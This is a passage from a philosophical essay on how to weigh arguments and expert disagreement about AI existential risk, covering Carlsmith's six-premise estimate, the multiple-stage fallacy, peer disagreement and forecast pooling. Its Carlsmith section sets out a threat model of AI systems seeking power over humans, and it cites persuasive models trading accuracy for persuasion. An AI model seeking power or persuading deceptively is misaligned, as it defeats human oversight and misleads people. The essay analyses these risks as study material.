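The ratio also has to describe the arguments that actually reach you, and those are not a random sample. Suppose one attempt to argue for a false claim has a 5% chance of producing something you can't fault, and one attempt to argue for a true claim has a 50% chance. The ratio is 10. Now suppose that twenty people try independently and you hear only the best result. The chance that a false claim will come with a flawless-looking argument is

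1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and for a true claim it is nearly 100%. The ratio has fallen from 10 to about 1.6, so the person who started at 1% should move to about 1.6% instead of 9%. People have been refining arguments about superintelligence for decades, and the versions that circulate are the ones that readers found hardest to answer. The same goes for the best-known arguments that AI is safe.

People differ in how well they can tell good arguments from bad ones. Participants in the AI Impacts poll rated a decoy argument about music the third most compelling of eleven, which suggests that many of them should put little trust in their sense of being convinced. A machine-learning engineer may be a good judge of whether AI systems will keep improving but a poor judge of what a superintelligence would do, since nobody has had practice at that. She could estimate how reliable her own sense of being convinced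 is by Alexander's method of reading the best arguments for several incompatible conclusions and counting how many seem flawless.

But the method only keeps people near the beliefs they started with, and gives them no way to choose those beliefs. A person whose friends all expect AI to kill everyone could use it to ignore every reassuring argument. Alexander makes a similar point when he says that in some circles the weird belief is that astrology doesn't work.

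### Claims we know better than the premises

Philosophers have a more confident version of this response. According to an old argument, you can't rule out that you are dreaming, so you don't know that you have hands. G. E. Moore reversed it, reasoning that he knew he had hands, so the argument had to contain a mistake, whether or not anyone could find it. David Lewis used the term "Moorean fact" for anything we know better than the premises of a philosophical argument against it.

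Moore's reply can be put in terms of probability. If an argument is valid, its premises can't all be true unless its conclusion is true. Someone who is 99.99% sure that she has hands can therefore give the premises of a valid argument that she has none at most a 0.01% chance of all being true, however plausible each one sounds.

Thomas Kelly defended Moore's approach in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision* (2005). He argued that when a general principle conflicts with our judgments about particular cases, we should keep the judgments and drop the principle, which is roughly the opposite of Huemer's advice about moral intuitions. In *Following the Argument Where It Leads* (2011), Kelly considered whether Moore was being closed-minded. He proposed that people follow the argument where it leads if they respond reasonably to their evidence and would have done so even if the evidence had supported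 a different conclusion. Moore could pass this test, since he would have stopped believing in his hands if he had looked down and seen none. The skeptics in the 2023 forecasting project could pass it too, because they named a discovery that would raise their estimate tenfold, but a skeptic who can't imagine any evidence that would worry her fails it.

Susanna Rinard replies to Kelly in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*. Nearly everyone agrees that science can overturn common sense, as when physicists showed that two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another. But scientific arguments also depend on philosophical assumptions, for example about when a simpler theory deserves more belief. If those assumptions are secure enough to defeat common sense in physics, a purely philosophical argument with equally secure premises could defeat it as well. Pickavance (2011),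 in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, also argues that Kelly's case fails, though the title grants that victories will be rare. (The skeptics in the title doubt that we have knowledge, not that AI is dangerous.)

"AI will not destroy us" is a poor candidate for a Moorean fact, because nobody can observe the next hundred years the way Moore could observe his hands. Humans have survived for a long time, but never alongside machines smarter than they are. A person can reasonably think that such machines will be harmless, but it would be odd to say that she knows it as well as she knows she has hands.

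The skeptic can't claim Moore's degree of certainty, but she doesn't need it to reject the usual AI-risk argument, which claims only that catastrophe has a substantial probability. She needs to be fairly confident that the premises are not all true, and previous arguments of the same kind that turned out wrong might give her that confidence.

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Jeremy Fantl extends Moore's approach to more ordinary beliefs. He argues that you can still know something after reading an argument against it, even if you find each step compelling and can't locate the mistake. For centuries, for example, nobody could say exactly what was wrong with Zeno's argument that a fast runner can never overtake a slow one, but anyone who had watched a race knew that something was. Fantl thinks that being an amateur can even make it easier to keep such knowledge. When an amateur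 can't find a flaw in an expert's argument, her lack of expertise is enough to explain the failure, so she has learned little about whether a flaw exists.

Fantl defends dismissing arguments against what one knows, so a skeptic can use his defense only if she already knows that the conclusion is false. If she merely thinks it unlikely, an argument that looks flawless should still move her to the extent that she thinks such arguments are more likely to appear for true conclusions than for false ones. People who treat doom as almost certain face the same restriction, so they can't dismiss an optimistic argument by claiming to already know the outcome.

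### Carlsmith's six premises

AI-risk arguments have another feature that makes people suspicious, which is that they are long. The skeptics in the 2023 project doubted that arguments with many steps were much use for forecasting. The figures behind Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 5% show why they might be right. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true:

| By 2070 | Probability | Chance that everything so far is true |
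|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the second sort seek power over humans, with serious effects | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
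| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought four of the six premises were more likely than not, but gave the conclusion a probability of about one in twenty. Someone can therefore accept most premises of an AI-risk argument and still find its conclusion improbable without being inconsistent.

The answer is also very sensitive to the inputs. Raising every figure except the last by 10 percentage points gives about 12%, and lowering them by 10 points gives about 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence whether the third premise deserves 30%, 40% or 50%. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah entered his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. He considered the difference tiny compared with everyone's uncertainty. Superforecasters who reviewed the report arrived at about 1%. Carlsmith read their written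 arguments and was not much moved, so people on the concerned side also keep their estimates after hearing the other side's case.

### Do stages make everything look unlikely?

Yudkowsky thinks that this way of estimating is a trap, and calls it the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. His example comes from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, lists them, from an early "free-for-all" to the "endgame" at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, so his estimate was

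0.5⁶ ≈ 2%

By the following March, Trump had survived four stages. By Silver's figures, his chance of surviving the other two was 25%, but prediction markets gave him about 75%, and he went on to win.

Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. First, people forget to estimate each stage's probability as if the earlier stages had already happened. Once Trump had won the early contests, he was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had pictured in August. Even people who know this rule tend to adjust too little, because they learn less from imagining a surprise than from living through it. Second, people overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make a claim look improbable by dividing it into more stages.

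Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen bodies could one day be revived. Kaufman replied that he had estimated each stage assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. A reader who had taken part in a large forecasting competition recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. One famous failure is weak evidence against it, since about one in fifty of a good forecaster's 2% predictions should come true.

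Carlsmith made his probabilities conditional, so he avoided the simplest version of the first mistake, but he may not have avoided the harder one. To judge his fifth premise, a reader has to imagine a world where powerful AI systems have already acted against their makers' intentions and caused serious harm. His 40% may be too low, because people in that world may have already lost control, or too high, because the harm may alarm governments into acting. The second mistake clearly applies to some extent, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the six premises is false. The Alignment Newsletter reports that Carlsmith would add a couple of percentage points for this reason.

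Avoiding extreme numbers can push the answer in either direction. If six stages each have a 90% chance and a cautious person says 80%, she gets 26% instead of 53%. But if each stage has a 10% chance and she says 20%, her answer is 64 times too high. So the objection helps the concerned side only if the premises are likely, which the two sides dispute.

A person can also inflate a probability by listing many ways for something to happen. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the reverse of the same error. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 10% chance, the chance of disaster is 65%. If the true chance of each route is 2%, the total is only 18%. People who avoid assigning very small probabilities will therefore overestimate the total risk from a long list of dangers. Anyone who estimates a risk by multiplying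 the chances of required steps could also estimate it by combining the chances of separate routes, or the reverse, and treat the gap between the two answers as a rough measure of how unreliable they are.

### Rules of thumb that AI-risk arguments fail

Most people never assign probabilities to the premises. At a White House press conference in 2023, a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that everyone on Earth would die because of AI, and the press secretary couldn't help laughing. Krueger (2023) describes this in *Facing AI extinction* and asks why so many AI researchers also dismiss the danger.

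Krueger, an AI researcher who is concerned himself, had already suggested an answer. Nobody has time to examine every alarming claim, so people use rules of thumb to decide which ones deserve attention. Krueger, in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, gives eight reasons that such rules supply for ignoring AI takeover:

- only outsiders such as Elon Musk worry about it;
- people have predicted disaster from every new technology, and the world got better;
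- nobody can explain concretely how it would happen;
- the idea comes from science fiction;
- no test could show that it is false;
- extreme predictions usually turn out wrong;
- the AI systems I train are stupid;
- it is too far off for anyone to plan for.

Krueger wrote these rules from the viewpoint of someone who barely knows the arguments, and he says that some contain factual mistakes, such as the claim that experts were not worried about AI at the time. A senior safety researcher complained in the comments that several of the rules were deliberate caricatures and that the post came close to mocking the people who hold them. Another reader treated one rule, "It can't be tested", more fairly by separating two meanings. It could mean that research goes badly when nobody can find out whether it is working, which is true and kept this reader away from AI safety for years. It could also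 mean that people should believe only what someone has already verified, which would rule out acting on any warning about a disaster that happens only once.

Some of these rules are less convincing now. Engineers, for example, would find it hard to call AI systems stupid after the incidents of 2026. The rule about failed predictions of disaster has held up better, but nobody would survive to point to a correct prediction of human extinction. Predictions of smaller disasters, such as the famines that the "population bomb" was supposed to cause, are a fairer test of how reliable alarming arguments are.

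*Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* tries to build the best possible case from that reaction, although its author finds the arguments for concern at least as strong. Part of the case rests on 12,000 years of economic growth. The total value of what humans consume has kept rising through plagues and wars, and extinction would end that trend. Readers pointed out that the curve behind this claim gives no prediction after 2047, and that a graph of production doesn't show that humans will be the ones consuming. Other trends point toward extinction, since almost every species that ever lived has died out.

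The post makes a cleverer argument about science fiction. People hear about an idea either because it is good or because it makes a good story. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 ideas are good, and that films use a tenth of the good ideas and a tenth of the bad ones. You hear about all 100 good ideas and the 90 bad ones that were in films, so 53% of the ideas you hear about are good. But only 10 of the 100 ideas in films are good, so it is reasonable to trust an idea less once you learn that it was in a film. The idea is still as likely to be good as one picked at random. It only loses the extra trust you would otherwise give it for having reached you.

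The post adds that theories often fail in ways nobody foresaw. In a comment below it, the author applied this to Yudkowsky's view, on which catastrophe is about 99% likely, and gave that view a 20% chance of being right. Someone who distrusts an argument is left with whatever she would have thought without it, and the author still put the chance of catastrophe at about 60%, because AI could cause one for other reasons.

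### The view from outside

*Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), by the programmer Maciej Ceglowski, is the best-known speech in favor of judging AI-risk arguments by the people and culture around them. He asks the audience to imagine that strangers in robes come to the door and say a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour's talk their case seems airtight, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you can tell from all your experience that they are a cult. Ceglowski calls weighing their reasons the inside view and judging them by signs such as the robes the outside view. He thinks people who worry about superintelligence look bad from the outside because they have a grand sense of mission, hope to live forever and resemble a religious group.

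He also challenges the argument on its merits. He says Stephen Hawking would have had trouble getting an unwilling cat into its carrier, so great intelligence doesn't guarantee control even over a much less intelligent animal.

The strength of the outside view depends on whether the warning signs would be absent if the danger were real. Anyone who sincerely believed that AI might end the world would sound apocalyptic and feel a sense of mission, whether or not the belief was true, so these signs are weak evidence that it is false. Isolation from critics is more informative, because a group with good evidence has less reason to avoid people who would check it. The outside view also changes over time. Few famous AI researchers talked about extinction in 2016, but several of the most famous have done so since.

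Several readers of the post on ridiculousness thought that rules of thumb are fine for deciding what to look into, but that people who have examined the arguments should mostly go by them. This is good advice for people who can judge the arguments, but someone who can't, and who would have found Velikovsky convincing too, has learned little by examining them and should keep using the rules. At least one AI safety researcher who knew the case for AI risk well wrote that six of Krueger's eight rules still made him more skeptical.

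### Do high stakes lower the bar?

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) objects to dismissing AI risk on such grounds. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* fail. A NASA official asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Managers overruled them, and the launch killed all seven people aboard. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the chance at about one in 100.

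Price suggests that humanity should demand at least the safety of commercial flights from AI, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million. Even this is lenient by his own principle. At that rate, a flight with 150 passengers has an expected toll of 0.000015 deaths. For AI to have the same expected toll with eight billion people at risk, the chance of disaster would have to be below one in 500 trillion. Nobody could show that any important new technology is that safe. But the choice of threshold hardly affects his conclusion, because the median skeptic's estimate of 0.12% in the 2023 project is 12,000 times the rate for flights.

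Price criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the journal's editors could not have had the expertise to rule one out, though he doesn't claim that it will happen. Since wrongly ignoring the danger would do far more harm than wrongly examining it, he puts a heavier burden of proof on those who want to set it aside, just as a criminal court puts one on the prosecution. He answers the objection that this would forbid everything by saying that experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny.

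In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers in the world, sets a similarly high standard for concluding that there is nothing to worry about. He has debated the subject many times, often with his friend Yann LeCun, and says that many of the objections he hears are intuitions of people who feel certain that there is no danger but can offer no convincing chain of reasoning. He thinks some others, such as "AI only predicts the next word", miss the point because the danger depends on what a system can do and what it aims at, not on how it works. Still others assume that AI will stay as it is now. Bengio admits that before ChatGPT, he and most of his colleagues thought such abilities were decades away.

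Bengio is less strict about intuitions on his own side. When critics object that nobody has a reliable model for predicting an AI catastrophe, he answers that the 5% median from a survey of researchers is still informative, because experts intuitively apply what they have learned about the world. That is sensible, but by the same reasoning, an experienced researcher's feeling that the risk is only 0.1% also counts as evidence, even if the researcher can't explain it.

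The appeal to high stakes also has a limit, because stakes affect how we should respond to a possibility but not how likely it is. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, it is still reasonable to check the kitchen when it sounds, even if you are almost sure there is no fire. But the alarm alone doesn't justify believing that the house is burning or taking drastic action.

### Believing a claim and looking into it

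Each response to a risk therefore has its own bar. If *L* is the number of lives at stake, *r* the fraction of the risk that a measure removes, and *c* its cost, counted in lives that the same resources could have saved, then the measure is worthwhile in expectation when the probability *p* of catastrophe satisfies

*p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*)

To use invented figures, suppose a research program loses 1,000 lives in this sense and removes 1% of the risk to the eight billion people now alive. It is worthwhile if the risk is above one in 80,000. Suppose also that a worldwide pause in AI development removes 30% of the risk, but 10 million lives are lost because it delays new medicines. The pause is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.4%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% should then support the research and oppose the pause, while someone who puts it at 20% should support both. They would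 be following the same rule, and they could fund the research together without first agreeing on the probability.

Investigating an argument is usually the response that takes the fewest resources, so it needs the least justification. Ceglowski opened his talk with an example from before the first atomic test in 1945, when physicists considered whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They thought it very unlikely but did the calculation anyway, and the result reassured them. Nobody can yet do a calculation like that for AI.

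The duty to investigate has limits too. Krueger thinks machine-learning researchers shouldn't refuse to consider the danger when someone they respect presents a careful case for it, but he is unsure whether they have to consider it if they have only seen headlines about Elon Musk. There are also far too many alarming claims for anyone to examine them all, and it is easy to invent a vast disaster. A reasonable rule would be to investigate a claim when evidence other than the size of the predicted disaster sets it apart, such as concern among people with a good record in the field. AI risk easily passes that test today. A researcher who has investigated it properly and remains unconvinced has done all that Price and Bengio can fairly ask of her, unless they have new evidence.

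### When machines write the arguments

Everything so far assumes that people wrote the arguments. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* considers what happens when AI becomes far more persuasive than humans without becoming reliably truthful. The main concern is that people would lose their justification for beliefs they formed through argument. If a friend tells you that a shop's lighting makes white shirts look red, you no longer have a good reason to think the shirt in front of you is red, though you haven't learned that it is white. Similarly, if you learn that machines can make anything sound convincing, being convinced by an argument is no longer much of a reason to believe its conclusion, even though you have no new evidence against it.

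Experiments show that this could happen, though not that it must. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) summarizes research in which AI was roughly as persuasive as people in many settings, and thinks some of the worries are exaggerated. In a 2025 study of 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But persuasive AI can also lead people toward the truth if whoever runs it wants that. When Thomas Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue with believers in conspiracy theories in 2024, the participants' belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

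The earlier calculation shows why the number of attempts matters as much as the skill behind them. If twenty people argue for a false claim, there is a 64% chance that at least one will produce an argument you can't fault, and if a machine makes a hundred attempts of the same quality, the chance is over 99%. At that point, you can find an argument that looks flawless for almost any conclusion, and Alexander's position becomes right for nearly everyone.

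AI-written text also makes it harder to decide which arguments to investigate. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who doesn't want to receive philosophy written by AI. He says that an article is stronger evidence that its view is worth thinking about if a human expert wrote it than if a language model did. An expert will seldom spend weeks on a long article about an idea she considers worthless, whereas a language model can write one about anything in a minute.

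This doubt mostly doesn't apply to the central AI-risk arguments, because Good, Bostrom and Carlsmith published theirs before such machines existed. New arguments are still open to it, whether they come from campaigners who want a pause or from companies that want to avoid one. Readers who can't rely on how convincing an argument seems will have to rely more on evidence that is hard to produce by eloquence alone, such as a forecast published before the event or an experiment that a hostile laboratory has repeated.

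## What should a reasonable person believe when informed people still disagree?

A database engineer who has seen headlines about AI and extinction, but has never read Bostrom, Carlsmith or Grace, might think the headlines are overblown and put the risk at 1%. Her estimate may be sensible given what she has seen, but she knows that other people have written whole books on the subject, which might be a reason to doubt herself.

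### Evidence she hasn't read

In *Knowing Our Limits* (2019), Nathan Ballantyne gives the example of Sammy, who formed a view about free will years ago after studying a dozen articles and a couple of books. In a library, she notices several dozen books on the question, most of which she has never looked at and some of which argue against her view. Ballantyne thinks this gives her a reason to be less confident unless she has grounds for discounting the books. Tobacco company funding might be grounds for discounting research on nicotine, but readers usually have no such grounds.

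Not having read the evidence can't be enough by itself to undermine a belief. Hardly anyone has read the medical studies on smoking, yet most people know it causes lung disease, and they have no reason to think the studies would contradict them. The engineer does have such a reason, because competent people think the arguments she hasn't read count against her view.

Jeremy Fantl defends dismissing some arguments without refuting them, and he is less worried than Ballantyne. In a review also titled *Knowing Our Limits*, Fantl (2020) thinks people may have good enough overall evidence to keep some controversial beliefs, just as anyone can reject a trick proof that 2 = 1 without finding the mistake. But the engineer knows far less about future machines than about arithmetic, so this defense doesn't help her much.

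Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% doesn't have to raise her estimate just because there are arguments she hasn't read. Unread arguments should change it only if she expects them, on balance, to favor one side. She can stay at 1% while admitting that a week of reading might raise her estimate to 10%, if she thinks the reading is much more likely to lower it. But she shouldn't treat the question as settled. If she then learns that the median AI researcher in a recent survey answered 10%, she has new evidence and needs a reason to stay so far below that figure.

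### What she should have known

It is harder to say whether she should have read more. Goldberg (2017), in *Should have known*, argues that a person should have known something she doesn't know if someone else legitimately expects her to be informed and she could meet that expectation only by knowing it. *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* illustrates his view with a doctor who has missed the widely available evidence that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and so believes that stress does. Her belief may fit everything she has read, but Goldberg thinks it is unjustified because patients rightly expect doctors to keep up with research.

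Goldberg distinguishes this from culpable ignorance, which is ignorance a person deserves blame for. If no sanitation worker passes some overflowing bins, we might say the sanitation department should have known about them, even if no worker is at fault. Similarly, an AI company might be responsible for knowing about a danger that none of its engineers had the job of studying.

Many philosophers deny that evidence a person lacks can make her belief unjustified. Goldberg (2024), who thinks it can, calls his position a minority view in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*. Benton, in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, finds it strange that if research a doctor should have read has already made her belief less justified, reading it apparently can't do so again, even though that is when we would expect her justification to fall. It seems simpler to judge the belief and the inquiry separately,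 and to say that the doctor drew a reasonable conclusion from what she had read but should have read more.

*Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* raises the further problem that a community can have bad expectations. If people in some society expect one another to disbelieve victims of sexual assault, Goldberg's account seems to allow them to ignore what the victims say. A review of Goldberg's book *To the Best of Our Knowledge* reports that he counts only legitimate practices, which must be fair and make beliefs more reliable. Without a restriction like this, machine-learning researchers could excuse themselves from reading about catastrophic risks simply by not expecting it of one another.

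### When do busy people owe these arguments their time?

On a view like Goldberg's, the answer depends partly on a person's role. People can expect an official who writes rules for AI or the head of safety at an AI company to have read Carlsmith, but nobody expects that of a baker. Speaking in public also creates a responsibility. Benton notes that when someone asserts something she doesn't know, others can complain that they thought she knew. A researcher who tells lawmakers that the risk of extinction is nonsense should therefore have read the strongest case for worrying about it, and a campaigner who tells them that extinction is almost certain should have read Grace's objections.

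The value of reading also depends on whether it could change what a person does. To use invented figures, suppose an official has $100 million to spend on technology policy, and ten hours of reading has a 5% chance of leading her to a choice that is worth 10% more. The expected gain is

0.05 × 0.10 × $100,000,000 = $500,000

or $50,000 for each hour of reading. The baker might not do anything differently, and she can leave the question open. *Evidentialism and Having Evidence* argues that a person's obligation to make her beliefs fit her evidence depends on whether she wants, or has a duty, to answer the question. If the baker has to vote on AI policy, she will probably rely on people who have read more, and those people disagree.

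### Can rational people agree to disagree?

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, people cannot disagree about how likely something is. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain that the people must be rational and have the same priors, meaning the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. Their current estimates and their rationality must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on.

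For example, suppose an urn contains either two red balls and one blue or two blue and one red, and Ann and Ben both think the two possibilities are equally likely. Each secretly draws a ball and puts it back. Ann draws red and puts the chance that the urn is mostly red at 67%, while Ben draws blue and puts it at 33%. When they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other drew, so both move to 50%.

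The general proof starts with all the situations that are possible given what is common knowledge. Ann's estimate is common knowledge, so she would give the same number, *a*, in every one of them, whatever she had privately seen. The average probability across these situations must therefore also be *a*. By the same reasoning, it must be Ben's number, *b*. Since Ann and Ben started with the same priors, they are averaging over the same situations in the same way, so *a* = *b*.

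But suppose Ann had started at 90% and Ben at 10%. Their two draws would have canceled out, leaving them at 90% and 10% with no more information to share. The skeptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 forecasting project seem to have been in a similar position, since they started from different assumptions about how the world changes. Bostrom and colleagues consider it especially doubtful that people have identical priors in practice.

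Common knowledge is also hard to achieve. The 2023 participants discussed their estimates with each other, but most people never learn what others honestly think. Even a sincere answer may reveal little, because answers can depend so much on a question's wording and format. Each side may suspect the other of bias, and then their rationality isn't common knowledge either. The disagreement over AI therefore doesn't prove that anyone is irrational.

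### Should equally informed people move toward each other?

Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* if they are equally well informed about a question and equally likely to judge it correctly. In *Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends splitting a restaurant bill evenly. One calculates that each owes $43 and the other calculates $45, and they have been equally reliable in the past. Christensen thinks each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in her own.

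Adam Elga defends a similar view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Before the friends compared answers, each would have said that if they disagreed, they were equally likely to be wrong. The disagreement gives neither a reason to change that judgment. If one friend favored her own answer every time they disagreed, she could eventually conclude that she was better at arithmetic than her friend without ever checking a bill.

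Thomas Kelly replies that this ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports an estimate of 1%. One person reasons carefully and says 1%, while her peer makes a mistake and says 40%. If both move to the middle, the careful person has given up a correct answer only because someone else made an error. Kelly thinks people should treat the disagreement as evidence but still weigh the original evidence too. He seems right, but his advice is hard to follow because the person who made the mistake also thinks she was careful.

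A long debate can even make a reasonable person more confident. Heinzelmann and Hartmann (2022), in *Deliberation and confidence change*, model someone who expects serious objections to her view and doesn't hear any. Suppose a skeptic at 1% expects a 20% chance of hearing a new argument that would raise her estimate to 4.2%. If the argument never comes, she should fall to 0.2%, because her 1% was already an average of the two cases:

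0.2 × 4.2% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 1%

In the same way, a concerned person who expected a strong reassuring argument and heard none could become more worried. This might help explain why weeks of discussion brought the two sides so little closer, although either side could also have failed to recognize a good argument when it heard one.

### Are superforecasters and AI safety specialists peers?

Superforecasters have good records of predicting events a few years away, but in the 2022 tournament they underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did. AI safety specialists know more about the systems and the arguments, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. Neither group has a record of predicting existential catastrophes. The two groups can be peers on this question despite their different strengths, as long as neither is more likely to be right.

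The participants in the 2023 project didn't treat each other that way, since each group expected to learn most from its own side. Elga accepts that this can happen in complicated disputes. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so each may already think the other's judgment is poor. Christensen wants people to judge an opponent's reliability on grounds independent of the dispute. By that standard, a skeptic can't dismiss safety specialists for believing in a serious risk, but she can point out how they chose their field. The specialists can point to the superforecasters' poor predictions about AI. Both points are fair, but neither justifies ignoring the other side completely.

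Disagreement should worry people most when any one of them can act alone. Suppose four companies each judge independently whether releasing a new system would be good for the world, when it would in fact be harmful. The company that most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to release it. In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, where the true value of release is −1 and each estimate has a typical error of 1, a single company would go ahead about 16% of the time, but at least one of the four would do so about 50% of the time. A company that is more optimistic than all the others should therefore lower its estimate before acting. Likewise, anyone who can block a project alone and is more pessimistic about it than all the others should raise their estimate before blocking it.

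### Turning two estimates into one

Suppose the baker regards the two groups as peers and wants a single number from their final medians of 20% and 0.12%. She could take the average:

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ 10%

She could also take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017

This is a probability of about 1.7%. The table compares the two methods before and after the debate.

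| Method | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.8% | 1.7% |

Eight weeks of debate lowered the average by a fifth and hardly changed the geometric mean. Choosing one of these methods over the other has a larger effect, changing the answer about sixfold.

The average makes sense if she thinks one group has the correct probability but doesn't know which. A 50% chance that 20% is correct contributes 10 percentage points, even if the skeptics say one in a trillion. The geometric mean gives much more weight to extreme confidence. If the skeptics said one in a billion, the result would fall to about 0.0016%, and if they said zero, it would be zero.

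*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes logarithmic pooling. For a yes-or-no question with equal weights, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. One advantage is that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose both groups see an event that multiplies their odds of catastrophe by 10. With the geometric mean, the baker gets about 15% whether she combines their estimates before or after applying that increase. With the average, she gets 53% if she combines the estimates first and 36% if she applies the increase first.

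Both methods are meant for people who have judged the same evidence. If two experts have independent evidence, their combined estimate can be lower than either individual estimate. In Lohn's example, estimates of 15% and 20% for the chance of a catastrophe combine to 4.2%, because each expert has found separate reasons to think it won't happen. The same calculation would turn 20% and 0.12% into about 0.03%. But the two groups in the 2023 project had discussed many of the same arguments, so the calculation would count some reasons twice.

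The organizers also chose the participants because they disagreed, so their combined estimates don't represent informed opinion in general. Still, if the baker considers the groups peers, an estimate between about 2% and 10% is reasonable. She would need an independent reason to trust one group much more than the other before settling on 0.12% or 20%.

### Reporting the evidence as well as the probability

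Lohn thinks a single probability can't express how much people don't know. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might guess that the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. But only one side in six is definitely a star, so Lohn puts your *Belief* in a star at 1/6. Up to four sides could be stars, so its *Plausibility* is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

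Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe but add two questions: how strong is the evidence that it will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? The answers could show that people disagree about something unexpected. Lohn gives invented answers that would fit the two groups' estimates at the start of the 2023 project:

| Group | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Unknown | Probability |
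|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

Here the groups agree completely about the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn doubts this was true, because the concerned participants thought the history of other species was evidence of danger.

Lohn calculates the probabilities in the table by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by all the evidence, leaving out the unknown part. If we instead split the unknown part equally between catastrophe and safety, the skeptics' probability becomes about 25% and the concerned group's about 50%. This reduces the difference between the groups from 250-fold to twofold without changing anyone's evidence.

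Plausibility can also mislead policymakers. Lohn suggests that high figures might encourage stronger action on AI, but any danger that nobody has studied will have a high Plausibility, because there is no evidence against it. Lohn also acknowledges that the methods for combining these numbers can produce strange results, and that experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities.

The two extra questions are still worth asking, because two skeptics can give the same 0.12% estimate for very different reasons. One may have strong evidence that AI will be safe, while the other has seen little evidence of danger and is guessing. The second has much more reason to expect that new evidence will change her mind.
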